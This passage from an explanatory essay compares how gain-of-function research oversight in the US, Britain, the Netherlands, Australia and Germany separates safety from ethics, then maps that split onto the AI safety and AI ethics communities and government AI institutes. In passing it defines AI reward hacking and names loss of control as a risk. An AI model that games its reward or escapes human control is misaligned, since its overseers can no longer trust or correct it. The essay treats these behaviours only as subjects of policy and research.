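Gryphon's finding that most alterations add little risk gives this reply some support. But a narrow definition protects useful research only if officials apply it correctly, and the inspector general's report gave some reason to doubt that NIH could always tell which research met the definition.

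### The policy that lasted until the day before it began

In May 2024, the White House published a policy that combined the rules for dual-use research with those for enhanced pathogens. It required special review for more studies than before, but fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered, which had worried many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Scientists and their institutions would make the first assessment, as the NSABB had wanted.

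People who usually disagreed about regulation liked the policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus, though he was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who tended to worry more about impeding useful work, was also largely optimistic, but said that much would depend on how officials interpreted the policy.

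Nobody found out how the 2024 policy would work. Institutions had prepared to follow it from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The replacement was more than ten months late.

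In the meantime NIH used the order's definition to decide which work to stop. On 7 May it announced in *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* that it would accept no new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June it said it would end support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest, according to a notice from the University of Maine. In July it suspended 40 experiments. Reason (2025) reports that Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers and a fierce critic of this research, called the order a "major step". Other critics were disappointed that the order did not impose an immediate ban.

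About half of the 40 projects concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026). Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd main target for rules meant to prevent a runaway pandemic.

### The July 2026 policy

The White House released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 28 July 2026. The policy, dated 20 July, divides the research it covers into four groups.

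| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if a national body has checked that it is not in the prohibited group |
| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and of local oversight |

To fall into the prohibited group, an experiment must meet two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are:

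- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or making a vaccine less effective
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Unlike the 2012 rules, the policy has no list of pathogens, so it can apply to any microbe or biological toxin.

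Scientists must assess their own proposals and certify the result in writing. If a project might be dangerous, the scientist and a local review entity write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the prohibited category. The national review body then reviews both documents and advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared harmless. These audits would help with unreported work, a problem that weakened the biosafety committees. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future life-science funding.

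Each local review entity must have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to add local residents and members of the biosafety committee. IBCs and IRBs, by contrast, must include outsiders. The new entities will make the first judgement about risks to society, but an institution can fill them entirely with biologists who have no conflict of interest.

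The national body must have broader membership. The policy lists 13 fields of expertise, including microbiology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. It mentions ethics only in that list. The government expressly replaced the 2017 guidance that contained the "ethically justifiable" criterion and added no similar criterion.

The national body will write its own criteria, so it could bring ethics back into review by considering who would bear the risk and whether those people had any say, but the policy doesn't require this. The "societal consequences" that the body must consider are harms to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security and the environment. In the hypothetical vaccine case, an ethicist on the body could point out that most of the deaths would be in poor countries, but would have no criterion in the policy to cite.

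The ban itself rests on a moral judgement. The policy's opening section states that for some research the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and that no one should do it "in any circumstance". This comes closer than any earlier rule to answering the question raised by Francis Black's remark about five or ten deaths. But the government gives no argument for its choice of which research to ban.

### Designing a virus on a computer

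The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves an entity of concern. A scientist may use software to design a more transmissible virus, and the gain-of-function rules apply only if a proposal includes plans to make the virus. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects.

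Containment rules would make little sense for a computer file, because it can't infect anyone. The case for some oversight is that someone else could use the design. The NSABB wanted to withhold details of the H5N1 experiments in 2011 for this reason, and the new policy includes dangerous information among the consequences reviewers should consider.

*Syria’s Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (Pandora Report, September 2026) described a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that researchers had tried to use its Claude models to plan experiments on bird flu. The mutations they wanted would help the virus adapt to mammals and spread more easily. The virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of the work looked like ordinary virology with mutations already found in nature. Reviewers of laboratory proposals have had the same difficulty telling ordinary work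 from dangerous work since 2011, but in this case a federal review body might not see the plans until someone applied for money to carry them out.

### Too vague, or clear at last?

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) supports oversight of pathogen research but objected to the policy the day after its release. ASM (2026) criticized its broad definitions, high penalties, and ambiguous line between "dangerous" and "potential dangerous" research. It expected the ban to make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, suggested that the government invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

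The complaint that the policy is ambiguous is justified. Research is prohibited if it has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and reviewable if it "could potentially" lead to one, which seems to mean a non-trivial likelihood. The policy gives no figure or example to separate the two. It also allows potential dangerous research after review, yet defines the required safety plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" such research. Although the ban is supposed to hold in any circumstance, a footnote includes an instruction to weigh the possible benefits for new medicines against the harm.

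A tuberculosis laboratory would have trouble applying these rules. To find out how long a new antibiotic will remain useful, scientists may grow the bacteria with small doses of it and see which mutations let them survive. They are trying to produce resistance, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the government may fund them depends on whether a resistant strain could significantly harm society, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

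Lipsitch and Gronvall had welcomed much of the 2024 policy but were unhappy with this one. Lipsitch told a reporter that its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ. Gronvall thought its purpose was to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. The policy's text doesn't prove that purpose, but vague rules with a five-year penalty could easily have that effect.

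The government mainly argues that researchers need one clear standard. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the earlier rules as complex and subjective, and promises that an independent, public-facing body will restore trust. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, says the policy fulfills his pledge of strong and transparent oversight. *U.S. Ends Gain of Function Research*, an editorial from the government's broadcaster, VOA, argues that scientific progress must never compromise public safety.

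The claim about a single standard is weak, because NIH also called the 2024 policy "a unified federal oversight framework". The case for the national body is better. Under P3CO, anonymous officials reviewed projects that their own department wanted to fund. The new body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly on its recommendations every year. ASPR plans to run it through a federally funded research centre, an outside organisation that works for the government long-term. Erwin Chargaff and the President's Commission had both called for more separation between NIH and the people who judge its research. But the agencies still make the final funding decision.

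### Still waiting for the reviewers

Neither the national body nor the guidance required by the policy appears to exist yet. Counting from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the body and until 17 November to issue the guidance, though the policy's opening section allows 180 days for that. In early December, ASPR still described the body in the future tense and had posted no reviews for 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, which tracks NIH notices up to 16 November, lists no guidance on the policy and tells institutions to keep watching for it.

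Pandora Report announced in September that two biosafety specialists, David Gillum of Arizona State University and Rebecca Moritz, were asking for comments on a white paper about how agencies should write the guidance. Moritz had handled compliance at Wisconsin during the H5N1 dispute. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their local review entities, and NIH's separate draft biosafety policy may soon give their biosafety committees more work.

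The delay matters most to scientists whose projects NIH has already stopped. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged research stays paused until the guidance and the review body are both in place. Some of it may be found harmless under the new definition, but no one is currently responsible for deciding that.

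## What happened in countries that divided the work differently?

Ethics had little visible effect on American decisions about gain-of-function research, even after the government made it part of the review. The separation of safety and ethics bodies could be the cause, but so could vague rules or NIH's role as both funder and regulator. Britain, the Netherlands, Australia and Germany divided the work differently, and their records suggest that an oversight body's mandate and powers matter more than whether safety and ethics share a committee.

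| | Safety advice | Ethics advice | Legal power over the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1976–1984 | Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group | None from the group, by its own choice | Health and Safety Executive |
| Netherlands | COGEM | COGEM, in separate reports | The responsible ministry |
| Australia | A technical committee | An ethics and community committee | Gene Technology Regulator |
| Germany | Central Commission for Biological Safety | German Ethics Council; local committees for research that others could misuse | State authorities, for genetic engineering only |

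### Trade unionists on a British safety committee

Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) first met in December 1976, six months after NIH issued its Guidelines. *Risk and regulatory culture* (Huzair, 2020) lists GMAG's members as eight scientific and medical experts, four representatives of the public, four from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), two from the employers' confederation and one from the universities. The experts held fewer than half the seats, two years before Joseph Califano added non-biologists to the RAC.

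The unions had seats because Britain treated gene splicing as a hazard at work. In 1973, a laboratory technician in London caught smallpox and passed it on to two hospital visitors, who died. The next year, Parliament extended workplace safety law to universities. From 1978, regulations under that law required laboratories to notify both GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of genetic manipulation work. GMAG could only advise, but Taylor's *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* explains that HSE inspectors could judge a laboratory by GMAG's guidance and could prosecute. These arrangements did not address ethics, but they avoided two weaknesses of the NIH system, because the law covered companies as well as universities and HSE did not fund the research.

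GMAG's broader membership did not broaden its discussions. Its terms of reference, reprinted in Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, covered risks, precautions, training and health monitoring. In 1978 a parliamentary committee asked why the group had not considered the wider aspects of the science. Mark Richmond, the bacteriologist leading GMAG's delegation, replied that its members had agreed early on not to address the merit of proposals or "the social ramifications of the science". New Scientist reported that the MPs were visibly shaken by his answer.

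The lay members affected how GMAG handled safety, but one dispute shows the limits of their influence. On 16 December 1977 the group adopted a special procedure for proposals that companies considered commercially sensitive. For a trial period of six months, only members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a declaration of confidentiality would see them. Hansard (1978) records that the TUC's nominees abstained from the vote and had still not signed a month later. So the laboratory workers' representatives could not review some of the experiments those workers might be doing. They may have had good reason not to sign, since confidentiality could have kept them from telling union members about a hazard.

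The unions' influence also depended on the chairman. Gordon Wolstenholme, the first chairman, tended to wait while the unions consulted their members. William Henderson, who took over in January 1979, promised scientists fewer delays and refused to wait for the unions. By March, GMAG's containment categories were close to NIH's.

The government abolished GMAG in 1984 and moved its work to a new advisory committee under the Health and Safety Commission, HSE's parent body. In Hansard's *Genetic manipulation advisory group*, the minister Peter Brooke explains that experts by then thought the hazards were real but smaller than they had feared, and that industry was using the methods on a large scale. Huzair reports that the new committee kept employers and unions but had no public-interest members. Taylor, its secretary, thought it had worked extremely well. His account is mostly about safety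 and industry's confidence in the rules, and on those points the British system looks stronger than the American one.

### One Dutch committee with two tasks

The Netherlands Commission on Genetic Modification (COGEM) comes closest to a permanent version of the joint body that the President's Commission wanted. Dutch law tasks it with advising the government on permits and safety measures for genetically modified organisms, and with informing ministers of ethical or social issues that it considers important. It can raise these issues without being asked.

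The law also requires an evaluation of COGEM every four years. The latest available, KWINK groep's *Evaluatie Commissie Genetische Modificatie* (2021), found 39 members, nearly all academics. Twelve sat on the subcommittee for ethics and social aspects, about as many as on each of the subcommittees for agriculture and medicine, but the ethics subcommittee produced a small share of COGEM's work.

| COGEM publications | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
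|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on permits and on classifying microbes | 62 | 73 | 59 | 68 | 81 |
| General advice | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Reports on ethical, social and policy issues | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Letters accompanying outside research | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Only 7 of the 384 publications were the kind of report COGEM uses for ethics. One reason is that permit advice has legal deadlines, as short as two weeks for laboratory work, so members do it first. The government followed nearly all of this advice, departing from it a few times a year at most. It did not have to answer the ethics reports and usually sent no formal reply. COGEM did not systematically track what happened to those reports, and several people whom KWINK groep interviewed thought that little came of them.

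COGEM also keeps ethics out of its permit advice. A member who disagrees with the majority can publish a minority view only on scientific grounds. An ethicist who accepts the risk estimate but thinks the risk is unfair to the people exposed can at most add a separate note. In its ethics reports, COGEM sets out the arguments without saying which it finds convincing. Most people interviewed thought this suited COGEM's legal role and protected its reputation for independence. But some ethics members told the evaluators they were unsure how far they should comment on technical drafts.

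A disagreement over houseplants shows why safety and ethics are hard to separate. In 2010 COGEM advised that scientists could grow modified kalanchoës in greenhouses at the lowest containment level, because the plant has no wild relatives in the Netherlands and can't survive outdoors there. It mentioned a remote possibility that pollen would reach kalanchoës on someone's window sill. The ministry cited the precautionary principle and required stricter containment. COGEM's *Status Report 2008* (2011) objects that there was no scientific uncertainty to justify this. The two sides mostly agreed on the biology but disagreed about how small a risk has to be before one can ignore it, which science alone can't answer.

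The joint arrangement did matter in 2009, when the environment minister, Jacqueline Cramer, asked COGEM for criteria to judge whether modified crops contribute to sustainable farming. Harm Waalkens, a member of parliament, objected that this was not a job for a technical body. COGEM wrote to him about its legal role and its members' expertise, but did not persuade him. Cramer still used the report as the basis for the Dutch position in a European debate. COGEM's ethics and social side had influence here because a minister had asked for its help with a decision she needed to make.

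The Rotterdam bird flu experiments were a harder test. According to a Dutch government letter to parliament, the ministry consulted COGEM and, on its advice, licensed the work under strict safety conditions. The ministry had to decide whether the work endangered people or the environment. COGEM could also have warned ministers on its own initiative that the experiments raised a larger question, but none of the reports it highlighted in March 2011 was about this. At that time Ron Fouchier, who led the experiments, chaired COGEM's medical and veterinary subcommittee. His role shows how few experts a small country has to draw on, but it doesn't show that he influenced the advice, because COGEM's rules barred members from decisions that touched their own interests. Although a committee responsible for both safety and ethics had considered the work before it began, the public dispute came only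 when the results were ready.

### Australia's deliberate separation

Australia deliberately separated ethics from safety. According to SeedQuest's *National Framework for the Development of Ethical Principles in Gene Technology* (2006), people consulted on the country's gene technology law told officials that ethics "must be quite separate" from the scientific assessment. They wanted an ethics committee that would advise ministers directly. Parliament of Australia's *Human medical research*, part of a Senate inquiry into the bill, records others arguing that ethics belonged in the law's stated purpose and not just in guidelines.

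Australia's *Gene Technology Act 2000* makes one official, the Gene Technology Regulator, responsible for licensing. The Regulator may issue a licence only if the applicant can manage any risks to human health and safety and to the environment. The Regulator cannot refuse a licence on moral grounds unless ministers have made the objection a "policy principle", which the Regulator may not contradict. This gives ethical objections a way to gain legal force that they lacked in the United States, but it depends on elected ministers, who do not appear to have issued a principle on an ethical question.

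Australia's original gene technology bill provided for three advisory committees, on technical matters, ethics and community views (Parliament of Australia, *The expert committees and ministerial council*). The ethics and community committees have since merged into the Gene Technology Ethics and Community Consultative Committee. According to the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Gene Technology Ethics and Community Consultative Committee (GTECCC)*, the Regulator and ministers can ask the committee about ethical issues, codes of practice, and how to consult the public about releasing modified organisms, but the listed topics do not include individual licence decisions.

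Unlike the American commissions, this committee is permanent, but it has met infrequently. It replaced two older committees in 2008 and held its 15th meeting in autumn 2021, according to the Gene Technology Ethics and Community Consultative Committee's *Communiqué* (2021). It has published a national framework of ethical principles. In 2011 it also pointed out that the Act deals with environmental ethics only to a limited extent, as ISAAA's *GTECC Discussion Paper* (2011) reports.

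In 2003 the Regulator licensed genetically modified canola, a type of rapeseed, for commercial growing after judging it as safe as ordinary canola. Several states then stopped farmers from planting it because they feared losing export customers. The Regulator could not consider economic or ethical objections, but the states could act on their economic one because they had legal powers of their own. The ethics committee had no such powers, so a minister would have had to take up any moral objection to the crop.

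A statutory review by the Australian Government (2006) concluded that the system had worked well and needed only minor changes. The review assessed a law meant to protect health and the environment, so its conclusion provides little evidence about whether the ethics advice made a difference.

### Germany's argument over misuse

Germany had a strong system for accidents by the time of the H5N1 dispute. Its Central Commission for Biological Safety advises the government on the risks of genetically modified organisms. By law, its members include scientists and people from trade unions, industry, and environmental and consumer protection. In remarks for the German Ethics Council (2014), its chair, Christiane Woopen, described accidental release as highly regulated, but deliberate misuse of research was less tightly regulated.

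Germany's federal government gave the problem of dual-use research to its ethicists, which the US government apparently had not done. The German Ethics Council is a permanent body of 26 members from fields such as philosophy, law, theology and science. In May 2014 it recommended a national code of conduct and new legislation. Its *Biosecurity* (2014) also proposed requiring researchers to get approval from a new national commission before receiving funding for dual-use research of concern. The commission would consider whether the likely benefits justified the risks (German Ethics Council, *Press Release 03/2014*, 2014). Some council members wanted to go further and have a federal agency approve the work.

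This directly answered the question that American committees had left open, and it would have affected few scientists. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group that follows genetic technology, published an article that supported the council's position and predicted about ten such projects a year nationwide.

The scientific organisations preferred to regulate themselves. Three weeks later, Germany's main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, issued their own recommendations, *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Wissenschaftsverantwortung* (2014), which asked research institutions to set up local ethics committees for security-relevant research. These committees advise scientists on whether and how to proceed, but their advice has no legal force. Because they can consider research in any field, they may notice risks that a fixed list of pathogens would not cover.

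Germany does not appear to have created the national commission, so it has in practice followed the scientists' plan. Salloch's *The dual use of research ethics committees* (2018) argues that Germany needs legal oversight as well as self-regulation, because biosecurity affects people far outside the scientific community. Although the local committees have "ethics" in their names, they depend on scientists and their institutions much as American biosafety committees do.

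The Dutch government made a similar choice. After the Rotterdam dispute, it asked the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) who should assess dual-use research, and the academy replied in *Improving biosecurity* (2013). The government then decided a separate advisory committee was unnecessary and left scientists to assess the risks themselves. Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for ‘dangerous’ research* reports that the academy complained of "the same uncertainty as before". The courts did little to reduce that uncertainty. One upheld the demand for an export licence in 2013, but slides published by UNODA, the UN disarmament office, show that an appeal court annulled the ruling in 2015. Fouchier's employer had already received the licence, so it had no case to bring.

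### How much can four countries prove?

COGEM is responsible for both safety and ethics and has a dozen members working on ethics, yet ethics has not become part of its permit decisions. GMAG was a safety committee that declined to discuss anything but safety, even with many lay members. Anyone who thinks a merger or a few more outsiders would have fixed the American system needs to explain why these arrangements did not bring ethics into the decisions of COGEM or GMAG.

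It is much harder to say how much difference the division makes. Britain had powerful unions when it designed GMAG, and a Conservative government that favoured deregulation when it closed the group. With the same members and rules, GMAG might have lasted longer under another government. Germany and the Netherlands are also not fully independent cases, because both apply the same European laws on modified organisms, and the German biosafety commission told KWINK groep that it had drawn on COGEM's publications.

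There is also no shared measure of success. The Dutch evaluators counted reports and interviewed people, which reveals more about reputation than about safety. Serious accidents with modified organisms are rare in the Netherlands, which some interviewees took as proof that the permit system works and others as a sign that it is too strict. A good safety record is consistent with both views, as it was in the American debate of the 1970s.

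None of the four gave its ethics advisers the main power of the President's Commission, which was to make agencies publish a reply within a fixed time. COGEM's reports might have had more effect if the ministry had been required to explain why it ignored them.

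## How closely does the division in AI match the one in biology?

The division in AI began much as biology's did, but it separates researchers rather than official bodies. Biology had separate official bodies for safety and ethics, but scientists such as Paul Berg and Maxine Singer followed the debates on both sides. AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together. Government institutes for AI came later, and those in the United States and Britain now concentrate on security and leave bias and rights to others. Neither can make a company hand over a model for testing, whereas NIH could at least withhold a grant.

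### How the two communities formed

AI ethics grew out of harms that people could already document, while AI safety grew out of harms that its founders expected. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates both as organised fields to the mid-2010s. AI ethics built on older research into how algorithms affect society and gained momentum when systems in everyday use began to visibly hurt people.

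The safety side began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with human ones. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning this worry into a technical programme. One of the paper's five problems is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, has strongly influenced the field.

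Biology's two systems had similar origins, in the Tuskegee study and in scientists' fears about recombinant DNA. But Congress and NIH created committees to address those concerns within about two years, while AI researchers spent most of a decade building separate conferences and literatures before governments set up institutes to test advanced models.

The two communities argued publicly in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. Critics who also worked on AI's harms objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harm the industry was already causing. *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, describes this dispute but argues that the picture of two camps is largely false, because people's views vary much more than it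 suggests.

The main complaint is that AI safety takes attention and money from AI ethics. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He is a mathematician who sympathizes with AI safety, so he may notice the ethics side's calls more easily. He also cites two preliminary studies of whether AI safety crowds out AI ethics. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023. The other, an experiment, found that exposure to safety concerns made people more willing to support work on ethics problems. Neither study is conclusive, but both are evidence against the idea that the two fields must compete for a fixed supply of concern.

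Biology had no close equivalent of this quarrel. Even the religious leaders who wrote to President Carter in 1980 did not accuse the biosafety committees of drawing attention away from ethics.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the gap between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to check whether each paper belonged. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

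The study scored authors in the same way, using all the keywords in their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. If these authors had chosen collaborators without regard to community, the figure would have been about half, since the two communities are similar in size.

The method produces some of this separation. Each paper's keywords are assigned to everyone who wrote it, so someone with only safety papers can't have a co-author with only ethics papers. Every collaboration across the divide must therefore include at least one author whose papers matched both lists. Such authors made up 51 percent of the network, though for some of them the match may reflect a single stray keyword. The 83.1 percent depends on how the calculation assigned these people to a side.

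According to the study's abstract, 5 percent of papers supply more than 85 percent of the links between the communities. This is the study's best-known finding, but the detailed results give the figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors joining the two sides. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. So the concentration arises mostly because a few prolific people connect most of this research network, whatever they work on.

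The share of safety–ethics pairs connected through co-authors is a better sign of separation. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9 percent of these pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random, a real but modest gap.

Co-authorship also can't show whether people read, cite or use each other's work. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this. They also left out journals, company reports and preprints, where much safety research first appears. Bo and colleagues instead surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds collaborated across disciplines less often and tended to value research on human subjects less. The team recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so its respondents were probably more open to collaboration than most.

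### Shared problems, separate papers

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model rated how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then sorted the papers into four forms of engagement.

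| Form of engagement | What the papers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Stay within one field | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Include both fields' concerns without debating the differences | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Debate the differences and look for joint solutions | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Reject the other field's way of seeing the problem | 32 |

The 95.4 percent is less worrying than it sounds, because the ratings could not detect a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, which is how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement. A researcher tracing circuits inside a neural network has little reason to discuss hiring bias, just as someone testing a safety cabinet has little reason to discuss informed consent. The small categories are also uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, they at first agreed only moderately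 with the model, and agreed substantially only after revising some of their own ratings in light of the model's reasoning.

Their comparison of topics is more useful. Researchers in both fields study why a model gave a particular answer, whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and how to find out what people value and make a system respect it. Other topics are studied almost entirely in one field. Only the ethics papers discuss involving affected people in design, and most research on the inner workings of models comes from safety researchers.

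The two fields connect mainly through work on values. About 31 percent of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged ones. But no bridging or confrontational paper dealt with making models robust against attack, while 20 percent of the disengaged papers did. This gap matters because safeguards can interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work showing that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias them against marginalised groups, which a team that measured only toxicity would have missed.

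AI's safety and ethics communities overlap more in what they study than biology's committees did. In a gene therapy trial, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviewed the virus and the institutional review board (IRB) reviewed the consent form. AI safety and ethics researchers may study the same model with the same tools, so a strict division of labour makes less sense for them.

### What the government institutes cover

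The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

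It is unclear how much the announcement changed. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle insisted that its work would not change. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

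Under its new name, the institute still covered more than deliberate misuse. In a statement of 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves". Loss of control, the safety community's central worry, therefore stayed within the remit, while a central subject of AI ethics was explicitly excluded. The institute still studies how AI models persuade people, which interests both communities.

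The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has an even narrower mandate. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign systems and resists "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The list does not mention bias, consent or civil rights.

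The US centre for AI safety is also weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politics influence its findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more money and prominence.

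The European Union, by contrast, has put both kinds of concern into one law, the AI Act of 2024. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, public bodies and some companies will have to assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to test for and reduce "systemic risk", which the Act defines to include harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health and security.

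Even so, safety and ethics remain partly separate in the details. The European Commission's 2025 code of practice for these developers names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but mainly when looking for additional risks. The Dutch commission COGEM has a similar imbalance between its two tasks.

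### Comparing the two systems

The table compares biology in the 1970s, when its system took shape, with AI in late 2026.

| | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is divided | Official bodies, by type of question | Mainly communities of researchers |
| Who pays for the work | Mostly the federal government | For the most advanced models, mostly companies |
| Can the funder enforce rules? | Yes, by withholding grants | Companies can restrain only themselves |
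| Containment before release | Physical barriers and weakened organisms | Possible while the developer controls the model |
| Knowledge of the hazards | Poor in 1975, much better by 1980 | Good for some present harms, poor for loss of control |

The first difference affects what a reform could achieve. The government could merge biology's committees or give one of them a new task, as NIH did when it put the RAC in charge of gene therapy. No official can merge AI's two research communities, though a funder could pay for joint projects and a government could assign both subjects to one institute.

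The comparison is weakest on funding. NIH had leverage over university scientists because it funded their research, but the companies that build the most advanced AI models fund their own. The biotechnology industry, where following the NIH Guidelines was voluntary, is a closer precedent.

The American and British AI institutes depend on similar goodwill from companies. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the American centre in May. A company could presumably withdraw from its agreement. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the British institute highly effective and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. It also warns that the institute's access to models is under threat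 because it has no legal power to demand it. The European Commission has that power under the AI Act and can fine developers.

The conflict of interest that Erwin Chargaff saw at NIH has a clear parallel in AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about the safety of AI systems rest on tests by the companies that make them or by evaluators those companies choose. The American centre has a milder version of the same problem. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed spreading AI through the American economy as one of its aims, so the people who test the models are also supposed to promote them.

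Containment works for AI while a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can test it, restrict who uses it or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. The religious leaders made the same point in 1980 about organisms that reproduce.

A single company, even a careful one, also can't contain a capability for long. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Biologists had a similar problem in principle, since other laboratories could repeat a published experiment, but an escaped strain of *E. coli* K-12 would probably have died out on its own.

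Many of the harms that concern AI ethics come from how people use a system, not from its escape. A hiring program that favours men, for example, does no damage until employers use it. Developers can test for bias in advance, but they also need evidence from the people affected. In this respect AI ethics is closer to research ethics than to biosafety. But researchers overseen by an IRB can identify the people in a study and ask for their consent, while a job applicant may not know that an employer is using a program to assess her.

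### Is biology simply the wrong comparison?

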